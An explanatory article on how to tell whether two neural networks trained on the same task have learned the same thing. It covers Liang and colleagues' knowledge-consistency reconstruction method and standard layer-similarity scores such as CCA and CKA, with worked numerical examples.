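# Knowledge consistency between deep networks trained on the same task

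## What does it mean for two networks to have learned the same thing?

Knowledge consistency is the degree to which two neural networks, trained on the same task, encode the same knowledge in their intermediate layers. *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019) named the problem while comparing pairs of image classifiers. The problem arises because training has many solutions, so two networks can reach the same accuracy on the same photographs and still differ in almost every number inside them. They may store the same information in a different order, or one may detect a pattern that the other does not.

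### Layers, activations and training runs

A deep neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds offsets, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations, and there is one for each unit (or neuron). In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces one score per class. Training, rather than a person, determines what the units in between respond to.

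Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the parts of a training run: an architecture, a dataset, an objective that measures performance on the data, and a learning rule. The rule starts from random weights and moves them in small steps in the direction that improves the objective. An experimenter can record every weight and activation along the way, so the hard part of comparing two networks is usually deciding what to compare rather than getting access to it.

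Training a network twice with the same procedure usually produces different weights. The computer draws the starting weights at random, shuffles the training examples, and often crops or flips the images at random. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines these draws, may not make the weights identical, because fast arithmetic on graphics chips can vary slightly from run to run. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with everything else held constant, weights diverged within 100 training steps on graphics chips but were still identical after 10,000 on ordinary processors.

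Training greatly amplifies these small differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They then trained it again with all the same random choices, but changed a single weight by one bit, the smallest change the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one network had an accuracy of 30.85% and the other 41.27%. By the end of training, both reached about 90%.

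Networks with nearly the same accuracy can still classify many images differently. When Summers and Dinneen varied only the starting weights across 100 runs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, yet two networks disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the test images. Two classifiers that each misclassify a tenth of the images could disagree on anywhere from none to a fifth of them. The average disagreement was 10.6% when only the order of the data varied and 10.5% when only the chip's arithmetic varied.

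### Activations and knowledge

Two networks with different weights can still have the same knowledge. Liang and colleagues define a layer's knowledge as the set of visual concepts that its activations encode. More generally, it is the set of input patterns that the layer encodes, regardless of the coordinates it uses to represent them. They call the activations "features", a word that many researchers now reserve for a single pattern that a network detects.

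Their toy example distinguishes activations from knowledge, and it can be worked through with numbers. If a layer of three units has activations x = (2, 1, 5) for some image, a unit in the next layer with weights W = (3, −1, 2) receives 3·2 − 1·1 + 2·5 = 15.

Now shuffle the three units. The permutation matrix A, with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), moves the third activation to the front:

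Ax = (5, 2, 1)

No position holds the number it held before. But the next layer can undo the shuffle if its weights change to match:

WA⁻¹ = (2, 3, −1), and 2·5 + 3·2 − 1·1 = 15

The result for every image is the same before and after the shuffle, because WA⁻¹Ax = Wx for any x. A second image with activations (1, 4, 0) yields −1 before the shuffle. After the shuffle, its activations are (0, 1, 4) and the result is still −1. Anyone comparing the two layers position by position would find disagreement everywhere, although every unit still responds to the same images.

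An ordinary network can produce the shuffled layer without an added shuffling step. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows that reordering the incoming weights in the same way is enough, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Three units have six orderings. For 512 units, the number of orderings has more than a thousand digits, and all of them compute the same function.

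Shuffling and rescaling are two of several weight symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by ten, its activation for the first image rises from 2 to 20. If we then divide its outgoing weight by ten, from 3 to 0.3, the next layer still receives 0.3·20 − 1·1 + 2·5 = 15. This works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for curved functions such as the sigmoid or tanh. With tanh, we can instead flip the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights without changing the output.

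A rotation mixes units. Rotating the first two activations by 90 degrees changes (2, 1) to (−1, 2), and rotating their outgoing weights the same way changes (3, −1) to (1, 3). The sum is still 1·(−1) + 3·2 + 2·5 = 15. A ReLU unit cannot output −1, so this particular rotation cannot occur in an ordinary ReLU layer, but it can in purely linear stretches of a network. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show that the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture of most language models, contains such stretches. There, a matching change in one weight matrix cancels any invertible change of coordinates in another.

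In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) automated the search for these symmetries and found previously unknown ones. Their method also finds symmetries in pretrained transformers.

There is no neutral way to decide which of these changes to ignore when comparing networks. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey the usual choices, from permutations up to any invertible linear map with a shift, and insist that the choice depends on context. If one axis of a word representation runs from "dark" to "bright", a rotation destroys the meaning of that axis, which matters to anyone interpreting it. A very permissive choice can also treat too many layers as equivalent. If every invertible linear map is allowed and a layer has more units than there are test inputs, all layers of full rank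 count as equivalent. Liang and colleagues normalise away overall scale and then measure how much of one layer a small trained network can reconstruct from the other, preferring linear reconstructions to nonlinear ones.

### Five levels of agreement

"The same thing" can refer to at least five kinds of agreement:

1. Predictions: the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.
2. Geometry: their layers place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.
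3. Usability: the later layers of one network can work with the activations of the other, after a small conversion.
4. Neurons and features: a unit or direction in one network has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs.
5. Computation: both networks reach the output by the same steps.

Two networks can produce the same outputs even though their hidden units compute different things. A classic small example is XOR, the task of outputting 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLU units are enough to solve it, in more than one way. A "difference" network computes max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a) and adds them. A "counting" network computes max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1), then subtracts twice the second from the first.

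| Inputs (a, b) | Difference network: activations | Counting network: activations | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The two networks make the same predictions on all four inputs, but the geometry of their activations is nearly opposite. The difference network gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) identical activations and separates (0, 1) from (1, 0), while the counting network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) identical activations and separates (0, 0) from (1, 1). No unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. The networks also compute their answers differently, since one compares its inputs and the other counts them.

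Usability is the exception, because each network can finish the task with the other's activations even though neither network's activations can be reconstructed from the other's. The counting network no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0), so no map, however complicated, can reconstruct the difference network's activations from the counting network's. But adding the difference network's two activations, then feeding the sum into the counting network's first unit position and zero into its second, gives the right output every time. An equally simple conversion works in reverse. Two layers can therefore be interchangeable for a task while each encodes something that the other lacks.

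Even the two networks' predictions agree on only some inputs. At the in-between input (0.5, 0.5), the difference network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1. Klabunde and colleagues point out more generally that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy.

Training can produce such splits on its own. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families, and the geometry of one family was nearly uncorrelated with that of the other. They also show that networks with spare units can compute the same function on every possible input and still have nearly uncorrelated geometry. The three-unit layer gives a rough idea of how this happens. Its activations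 for the two images, (2, 1, 5) and (1, 4, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.27. After the tenfold rescaling, they become (20, 1, 5) and (10, 4, 0), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.92, while the outputs remain 15 and −1.

Two networks can have matching geometry without having matching neurons. A rotation preserves every distance between inputs but mixes the units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron in a layer while keeping them in separate subspaces.

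Whether two networks perform the same computation depends largely on how finely one describes the steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sort the list and check it, while others look for duplicates by counting, and all score above 96%. Few people would call these the same procedure, but other cases are less clear. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two qualitatively different algorithms in networks trained to add hours on a clock face. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

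If two networks give different outputs, it is fairly safe to infer that their activations differ at some layer, though the final classification step could account for the whole difference. Identical outputs don't imply that the activations are the same.

### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

Liang and colleagues look inside networks because test accuracy measures only predictions. They argue that if test data have leaked into the training set, or if the data shift after training, a good score is weak evidence that the network relies on sound patterns.

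In a small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a model trained on images with a marker planted in one corner scores 98.0% on test images with the marker and 63.0% on clean ones. If every test image had carried the marker, the model would have looked excellent, and comparing its score with another model's would not have revealed its reliance on the marker. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) makes the general point that matched accuracy is insufficient whenever the test set preserves the shortcut.

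Comparing the insides of two networks is a different kind of check that needs no labelled answers. Liang and colleagues expect knowledge that both networks encode to be generally more reliable than knowledge found in only one. However, two networks trained on the same marked images would probably both rely on the marker, in which case they would share the same mistake.

Consistency also matters because researchers who work out how one network performs a task usually hope that their explanation holds for others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify that hope. He examined the Pythia family of language models, in four sizes with nine random seeds each, for attention heads (components that draw information from other words in the text) that concentrate on the immediately preceding word or word fragment. These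 heads consistently appeared at around 1,000 training steps across seeds, but their position in the network varied considerably more. An explanation of when these heads form may therefore carry over to a new seed, but one that names a particular head probably will not.

The mechanism itself may also differ, not just its position. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares seeds of the smallest Pythia model, trained on the same text in the same order, and concludes that different mechanisms may support the same capability. The evidence is similar across model families. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Sun and Toneva cite earlier studies that traced the components responsible and found that two sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, use one circuit for this task, while the Pythia models consistently use another.

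## How can a layer be split into shared and unshared knowledge?

Liang and colleagues measure how much of a layer in network B is also present in network A. They record activations from a layer in each network for the same images, then keep both networks frozen while they train a small third network to compute B's activations from A's. The part of B's activations that the third network can reconstruct is the consistent component, and the rest is the inconsistent component. Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) first posted the method as *Knowledge Isomorphism between Neural Networks*. The version published in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, replaced "isomorphism" with "consistency" in the title.

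### Orders of consistency

Some reconstructions are harder than others because they need a nonlinear map. Suppose a unit in A has the activations −2, −1, 1 and 2 for four images, and a unit in B has their absolute values, 2, 1, 1 and 2. No linear map can turn A's activations into B's, because no single weight turns both −2 and 2 into 2. A single layer of ReLUs can, since ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|.

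B's unit is therefore consistent with A's at order 1, meaning that the reconstruction needs one nonlinear step. Order 0, the strictest level, allows only a linear map, and common linear similarity scores also compare layers at this level. Liang and colleagues reason that a nonlinear map has to estimate, or "guess", activations that the source layer does not represent directly, so fewer nonlinear steps mean less guessing.

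Their reconstructing network, g, sorts its own output by order. It has K + 1 branches, and branch k passes A's activations through k nonlinear layers. The code for the paper, which nexuslrf posted as *Knowledge Consistency*, uses three branches by default, so K = 2. If x stands for A's activations and x* for B's, g computes:

h₂ = W₂x

h₁ = W₁[x + p₂ · ReLU(h₂/σ₂)]

g(x) = W₀[x + p₁ · ReLU(h₁/σ₁)]

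The W's are tables of weights that training adjusts. Each step combines x with the output of the more deeply nested step, and the gains p₁ and p₂ set how strongly that output counts. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of each element of h, keeps the gains meaningful, because otherwise training could halve a gain and double the weights that feed into it without changing what g computes.

Nothing so far stops a complicated branch from doing a simple branch's work. Since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, two ReLUs can pass a number through unchanged, and a linear relationship could end up in any of the three branches. The loss that training minimises discourages this:

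Loss = ‖g(x) − x*‖² + λ(p₁² + p₂²)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using the nonlinear branches. With λ = 0.1, a gain of 0.5 adds 0.025 to the loss, so it reduces the total loss only if it lowers the error by more than that. Branch 0 has no gain and therefore no penalty, so training tends to put as much of the reconstruction as possible in the simplest branch that can handle it.

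### Making the parts add up

The branches are hard to separate after training because h₁ mixes signals of different orders before the next ReLU. If those signals are 3 and −1, the ReLU receives their sum, 2, and outputs 2. Applying the ReLU to each signal separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

Liang and colleagues solve this by recording which ReLUs are on and which are off for every image. A ReLU multiplies its input by one if the input is positive and by zero otherwise. Once those ones and zeros are fixed, g consists only of multiplications and additions, so its output splits exactly. In the example, the ReLU is on, so 3 and −1 pass through unchanged and add up to 2, the correct output.

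A version of g with one unit per layer shows the whole calculation. Let x = −1, W₂ = −4, W₁ = 3, W₀ = 2, both gains be 0.5 and both σ's be 1. Then:

- h₂ = −4 · (−1) = 4
- h₁ = 3 · (−1 + 0.5 · 4) = 3
- g(x) = 2 · (−1 + 0.5 · 3) = 1

Both ReLUs are on. Following each path through the network separately gives:

- order 0: 2 · (−1) = −2
- order 1: 2 · 0.5 · 3 · (−1) = −3
- order 2: 2 · 0.5 · 3 · 0.5 · (−4) · (−1) = 6

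These add up to 1, the output of g. If B's actual activation is 1.5, the remaining 0.5 is the inconsistent component, Δ. For any layer, the full split is

x* = x⁽⁰⁾ + x⁽¹⁾ + … + x⁽ᴷ⁾ + Δ

The sum is exact, but the order labels are slightly imprecise. Without the order-2 signal, h₁ in the example would have been −3, so its ReLU would have been off and the order-1 part would have been 0 instead of −3. The order-1 component therefore depends on the order-2 branch, which helped turn the ReLU on. Components can also be large and partly cancel, as −2, −3 and 6 do here.

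### Results for networks trained on bird photographs

Liang and colleagues use the split to measure how much changes when they train the same architecture twice. They define instability as Var(Δ)/Var(x*), taking each variance over all units and images. Instability is 0 if g reconstructs everything and 1 if g does no better than a constant. One minus the instability is R², the share of variance that g explains.

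The main experiments used photographs of 200 bird species from the CUB200-2011 dataset, cropped to the bird. Liang and colleagues compared AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-34, three image classifiers of increasing depth. In one experiment, the networks had the same training images but different starting weights. In the other, the researchers split the images randomly into two halves and trained one network on each.

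The four variance columns below come from the networks with different starting weights. "Conv" stands for a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

| Layer | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Left over | Instability, different starting weights | Instability, different training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv4 | 105.80 | 10.51 | 1.92 | 11.14 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
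| AlexNet conv5 | 424.67 | 73.73 | 43.69 | 71.37 | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| VGG-16 conv4-3 | 1.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16 conv5-3 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-34 last conv | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.75 | 0.776 | 0.275 |

For AlexNet's conv4, the four variances add up to 129.37, and 11.14/129.37 = 0.086. For ResNet-34, they add up to 3.54, and 2.75/3.54 = 0.777, which matches the reported 0.776 apart from rounding. The other three rows agree to within 0.002. The components' variances add up to the variance of the whole only when the components are uncorrelated, which the method does not guarantee. The close match suggests that Liang and colleagues used the sum as their total.

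In four of the five layers, a linear map accounts for most of the variance, from 69% in AlexNet's conv5 to 82% in its conv4. Two AlexNets with different starting weights therefore have layers that look unrelated when compared number by number but are largely linear transformations of each other. In ResNet-34, the linear map accounts for only 19% of the variance, and the two nonlinear branches add less than 4%.

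Within AlexNet and VGG-16, the later layer is always less stable than the earlier one. Liang and colleagues suggest that overfitting causes this. Deeper layers can represent more complex patterns but need more images to learn them reliably, so with a small training set each network may learn different ones. ResNet-34 did poorly with so few images in another of the paper's experiments, where networks trained from scratch on the birds had an accuracy of about 31%, against 43% for VGG-16.

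But overfitting does not explain the last column. Each network in that experiment trained on only half the images, which should have made overfitting worse, yet instability for ResNet-34 fell from 0.776 to 0.275. It rose somewhat for AlexNet's conv5 and barely changed for three of the other layers.

The published results are consistent with several explanations. Liang and colleagues do not report whether the two half-data networks started from the same weights. If they did, that may have kept the networks similar, and the 0.776 would have more to do with starting weights than with scarce data. The result could also be due to chance, because the settings that nexuslrf lists for the bird images include only two random seeds, 0 and 5, so each figure may rest on a single pair of networks. Or g may have trained badly on one of the ResNet-34 pairs, since Δ includes both failed reconstruction and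 real differences in knowledge.

*Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a later study co-authored by Liang's collaborator Quanshi Zhang, gives the overfitting account some support. The researchers trained ResNets of 8 to 44 layers on between 200 and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. They extracted the part of each network's last layer that it shared, up to linear maps, with two reference networks. Networks trained on more images shared more. However, the reference networks had trained on the whole of CIFAR-10, so networks with more images also had training data more like theirs, and some of the extra agreement could come from that similarity rather than from less overfitting.

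### What the order measures

Liang and colleagues call the number of nonlinear layers "just a rough approximation" of how difficult a reconstruction is, because no standard measure of guessing exists. A nonlinear layer counts as 1 whether it simply drops a sign or does something far more complex.

The count also depends on where in a layer one reads the activations. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, studied this while looking for the right way to compare artificial networks with brains. They trained copies of an AlexNet that differed only in random seed, and replaced the ReLU with softplus (a smoothed ReLU) followed by noise. They then predicted one copy's activations from another's and scored the predictions on held-out images.

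The copies were close to linearly related at every layer just before the nonlinear function, but a linear map was only moderately accurate just after it, especially in the middle layers. By the next layer's inputs, the copies were again close to linearly related. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation "zippering". In Liang and colleagues' terms, the same two networks would be mostly consistent at order 0 before the nonlinear function and noticeably less so immediately after it.

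Thobani and colleagues inverted the softplus, applied a linear map, and then applied the softplus again. This predicted one network's activations from another's much better than a linear map alone, and a seven-layer network trained on a million activation patterns did not do substantially better. The nonlinear part of a reconstruction may therefore reflect only the known shape of the activation function, rather than something one network has learned and the other has not.

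This may also help explain why Liang and colleagues found so much order-0 consistency. They name their layers after convolutions, and the published code collects the outputs of numbered convolutional layers. If those outputs came from before the ReLU, the softplus experiment suggests that the relationship between them would be mostly linear.

An alternative to splitting a layer by order is to find the simplest map that is accurate enough. *Sheaf-Laplacian Obstruction and Projection Hardness for Cross-Modal Compatibility on a Modality-Independent Site* (2026) defines projection hardness as the first class in a nested family of maps, ordered from simple to complicated, that reaches a chosen error on a fixed set of samples.

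AlexNet's conv4 shows how much the choice of error tolerance matters. If we treat the variances in the table as additive, the linear part leaves 18.2% of the layer unexplained, adding order 1 leaves 10.1%, and adding order 2 leaves 8.6%. The layer therefore counts as order 0 with a tolerance of 20% and as order 2 with 10%. With 5%, even all three branches together are not enough.

### Dependence on the reconstructing network

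The split also changes with λ, which Liang and colleagues set to 0.1 for most networks and 8.0 for AlexNet's activations. They explain that AlexNet's activations are noisy and leave a considerable inconsistent component. However, AlexNet has the smallest instability in the table.

The scale of the activations may matter more than noise here. The derivation assumes that activations have unit variance, but the variances in the table add up to between 1.1 and 613, so they appear to be in each layer's original units. If g was trained in those units, with the error averaged over a layer, the penalty's effective strength depends on the ratio of λ to the layer's variance. That ratio is highest for VGG-16's conv5-3, at 0.088, and then falls through VGG-16's conv4-3, AlexNet's conv4 and ResNet-34 to 0.013 for AlexNet's conv5. The nonlinear branches' share of the reconstruction rises in the same sequence,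 from 3.7% to 21.7%. Five layers are too few to prove a connection, but comparing orders across architectures looks risky when the penalty may be six times weaker for one layer than for another.

A larger g would change both Δ and the split. In principle, a powerful enough g can reconstruct any layer perfectly on a fixed set of images by memorising the pairs of activations, as long as no two images with different activations in B have identical activations in A. According to nexuslrf, the researchers fitted g to activations from the training images, and a low Δ on those images would be weaker evidence of shared knowledge than a low Δ on new ones. Conversely, a g that is too small or not fully trained makes some shared knowledge look unshared.

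In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a hypothetical algorithm. These methods test the match by swapping part of the state for the corresponding part from another input. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also got a perfect score when matching an algorithm to language models with random weights, on the task of continuing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. Liang and colleagues' g is far less flexible, with only two nonlinear layers and a penalty on both, but the result is still a good reason to rely more on the order-0 component than on the total.

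Thobani and colleagues saw a milder form of the same trade-off. Their seven-layer network predicted matching layers well, but it made different layers of the network being compared look more alike than the softplus correction did. This flexibility makes it harder to identify which layer is being compared.

The exact size of the reconstructing network may matter less. Ren and colleagues varied that network's width and found similar distributions of complexity each time. But they tested this on one network, which they had trained to imitate another network with random weights, and their method reconstructs a layer from the original image, not from a second network's activations. They also say a network as deep as the target usually cannot learn to reproduce it fully, so they treat their orders of complexity as relative.

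### Direction

Reconstructing B from A can give a different result from reconstructing A from B. In the example of the two units, A's activations determine B's, but a 2 in B could have been either 2 or −2 in A, and no number of layers will recover the sign. Instability would be zero when reconstructing B from A and high when reconstructing A from B. For the networks trained on separate halves of the bird images, Liang and colleagues report the average of the two directions, which would hide such a difference.

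The researchers compared an AlexNet that classified 56.97% of the birds correctly with a ResNet-34 that classified 73.09% correctly. They used the term "unreliable features" for the AlexNet features that the ResNet could not reconstruct, and called the ResNet features that the AlexNet could not reconstruct the AlexNet's "blind spots". These names assume that the stronger network's activations are ideal for the task. The reconstruction shows only that one network has something the other lacks, and a weaker network could have picked up a useful pattern that the stronger one missed. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the shared part is more reliable, and the paper includes some, along with applications to network compression and distillation.

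The direction of reconstruction is easier to interpret when one task contains the other. Liang and colleagues trained one VGG-16 to distinguish 320 species of birds and dogs, and another only to tell birds from dogs. The first network could reconstruct more of the second than the second could of the first, which is expected if telling species apart takes more knowledge. They show this with pictures of the components but report no numbers.

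### Variance and usefulness

Instability weights knowledge by variance, but a pattern can matter a great deal without varying much. If a unit with 1% of a layer's variance is the only one that separates two similar species of gull, losing it raises the instability by only 0.01, yet the later layers can no longer distinguish the two species. Conversely, a large Δ may consist mostly of variation that doesn't affect the later layers' output.

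A language model's layers can closely resemble another model's even when it predicts text far worse. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) trained a corrupted model until its layers scored about 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to an intact model's on CKA, a standard similarity measure. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the intact model's. When Han instead trained the corrupted model to match the intact model's outputs, its perplexity returned to within about 1% of the intact model's, although its layers resembled the intact model's no more closely than before.

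## How alike are two layers by the standard similarity scores?

A similarity score is a single number that measures how alike two layers' activations are on the same inputs. The best known is CKA, on which Han's corrupted language model reached 0.99. The standard scores don't require training a reconstructing network, so they are quick to compute and have no λ to choose. But they can give very different results for the same pair of layers, because each one ignores different changes to the activations.

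### The main scores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) picks one weighted sum of units in each layer so that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible across the inputs. It then picks a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is usually the mean of these correlations.

A direction that barely varies counts as much in that mean as one that accounts for most of the layer's variance. Two variants are meant to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first drops the directions with the least variance, often keeping just enough directions to account for 99% of the total variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the original activations.

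Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two layers relate the inputs to one another. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the other layer. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks and showed that there is a second way to compute it. For each layer, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. This gives two tables of similarities between inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables.

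The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses even less of the geometry. It is the fraction of an input's k closest other inputs that are the same in both layers, averaged over all inputs.

A small example shows how far apart these scores can be. Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one network, and a second network stretches the second coordinate threefold, giving (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Each coordinate is perfectly correlated with its counterpart, so both canonical correlations are 1. For CKA:

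- YᵀX has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 4 + 36 = 40
- ‖XᵀX‖ = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83
- ‖YᵀY‖ = √(2² + 18²) ≈ 18.11
- CKA = 40 / (2.83 · 18.11) ≈ 0.78

For the neighbour score, let k = 2. In the first network, the two inputs closest to (1, 0) are (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the second, the closest is (−1, 0) and the other two tie for second place, so the two lists share one neighbour out of two. The same is true of the lists for (−1, 0). The other two inputs keep both their neighbours, so the average score is 0.75. Some researchers first scale each input's activations to length one, which would make the two networks identical here and raise the score to 1.

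| Score | Changes to a layer that leave it the same | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| SVCCA | Invertible linear maps that do not alter which directions it keeps | 1 |
| PWCCA | Uniform rescaling; even a rotation can alter its weights | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotations and uniform rescaling | 0.78 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | 0.75 |

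If the question is whether each network has the information that the other has, the right score is 1. CKA is poorly suited to that question because it gives nearly the same score whether a pattern is faint or missing. If the second network lost its first coordinate, a linear reconstruction of the first network from the second would explain 50% of the variance instead of 100%, but CKA would only fall from 0.78 to 0.71.

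### Matching layers from different seeds

Kornblith and colleagues preferred a score that is sensitive to stretching, partly because networks trained from different starting weights have similar high-variance directions. The distances between inputs are therefore similar too, and CCA doesn't measure that similarity. Another reason is that CCA generally can't distinguish layers that have more units than there are inputs.

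Kornblith and colleagues proposed a check for similarity scores. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other. They tested this on every pair of ten 10-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right about one time in ten. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, SVCCA 15.1% at best, and PWCCA 11.1%. Plain CCA was correct 1.4% of the time using the mean correlation and 10.6% using the mean squared correlation.

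This result did much to establish CKA, and it held up when *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared five ResNet-18 networks. It is weaker evidence against CCA than it looks, because differences in width between layers may explain part of CCA's failure. When Kornblith and colleagues ran the check on transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every score did better than guessing.

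Finding the right layer also doesn't require much shared knowledge. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two networks had in common were mainly the ones with the highest variance. The layer just before classification had about ten of these, matching the number of classes in CIFAR-10. A high CKA there could mean little more than that both networks separate the same ten classes.

### Which scores pass which tests

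*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 24 scores on a broader set of six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (data about linked items). In two of the tests, the networks differ only in random seed, and a good score should be lower for pairs whose accuracy or individual predictions differ more. Three others use groups of networks that should differ internally. Some groups were trained on partly random labels, some on data with planted shortcuts that revealed the label to varying degrees, and some with varying amounts of data augmentation (random alterations to the training examples). A good score should be higher for two networks from the same group than for two from different groups. In the last test, a good score should be higher for layers close together in one network than for layers far apart.

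The table gives results for four of the scores. The first number in each cell is for ResNet-18 on photographs and the second for BERT, an older language model, on film reviews. Jaccard similarity, a nearest-neighbour score, is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct neighbours on the two lists combined.

| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
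| Differences in accuracy | −0.02 / −0.33 | 0.29 / −0.08 | 0.36 / −0.06 | −0.11 / 0.17 |
| Differences in predictions | 0.13 / −0.32 | 0.21 / 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.48 | 0.36 / 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.81 / 0.27 | 1.00 / 0.64 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.35 |
| Planted shortcuts | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.55 / 0.36 | 1.00 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 0.61 | 0.79 / 0.39 |
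| Distance between layers | 0.11 / 1.00 | 0.20 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.96 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, and the middle three measure how well a score separates the groups. A value of 1 is perfect in every row.

No score was best for every type of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend Jaccard similarity for vision models, CKA or a related score called distance correlation for language models, and neighbour scores for graphs.

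The shortcut test comes closest to measuring whether two networks have learned the same thing. On photographs, CKA and Jaccard similarity separated the groups perfectly, so they can detect when two image classifiers rely on different cues. For BERT, none of the four scores did better than 0.64.

The scores did worse at tracking predictions. Networks that differ only in random seed can disagree on many inputs, and the best correlation in the table between a similarity score and this disagreement is 0.54. The test itself may explain part of the shortfall, because networks that behave identically can still differ internally, and Klabunde and colleagues compared only the last hidden layer in every test except the one on distance between layers.

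### Similarity by chance

Two completely unrelated layers can have a CKA of 0.5, which sounds like moderate agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two sources of false similarity, the width of the layers and the depth of the networks.

If two layers of d units each have independent random activations, every pair of units across the layers will still show a small accidental correlation over a limited number n of inputs. CKA adds up the squares of these d² correlations, so they cannot cancel. Gröger and colleagues prove that for units with variance 1 the expected sum is d²/(n − 1), and that after CKA's normalisation the chance level grows like d/n.

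In the simplest case, where a layer's units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the chance level of CKA is roughly d/(n + d) for n inputs and d units. With 1,024 of each, it is about 0.5.

For neighbour scores, by contrast, the chance level does not depend on how wide the layers are. If two layers are unrelated, each input on one layer's list of k neighbours has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being on the other's, where n is the number of inputs. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. It can be high in a tiny sample, such as the stretched example, where two neighbours and four inputs give 2/3, so the score of 0.75 was barely better than chance.

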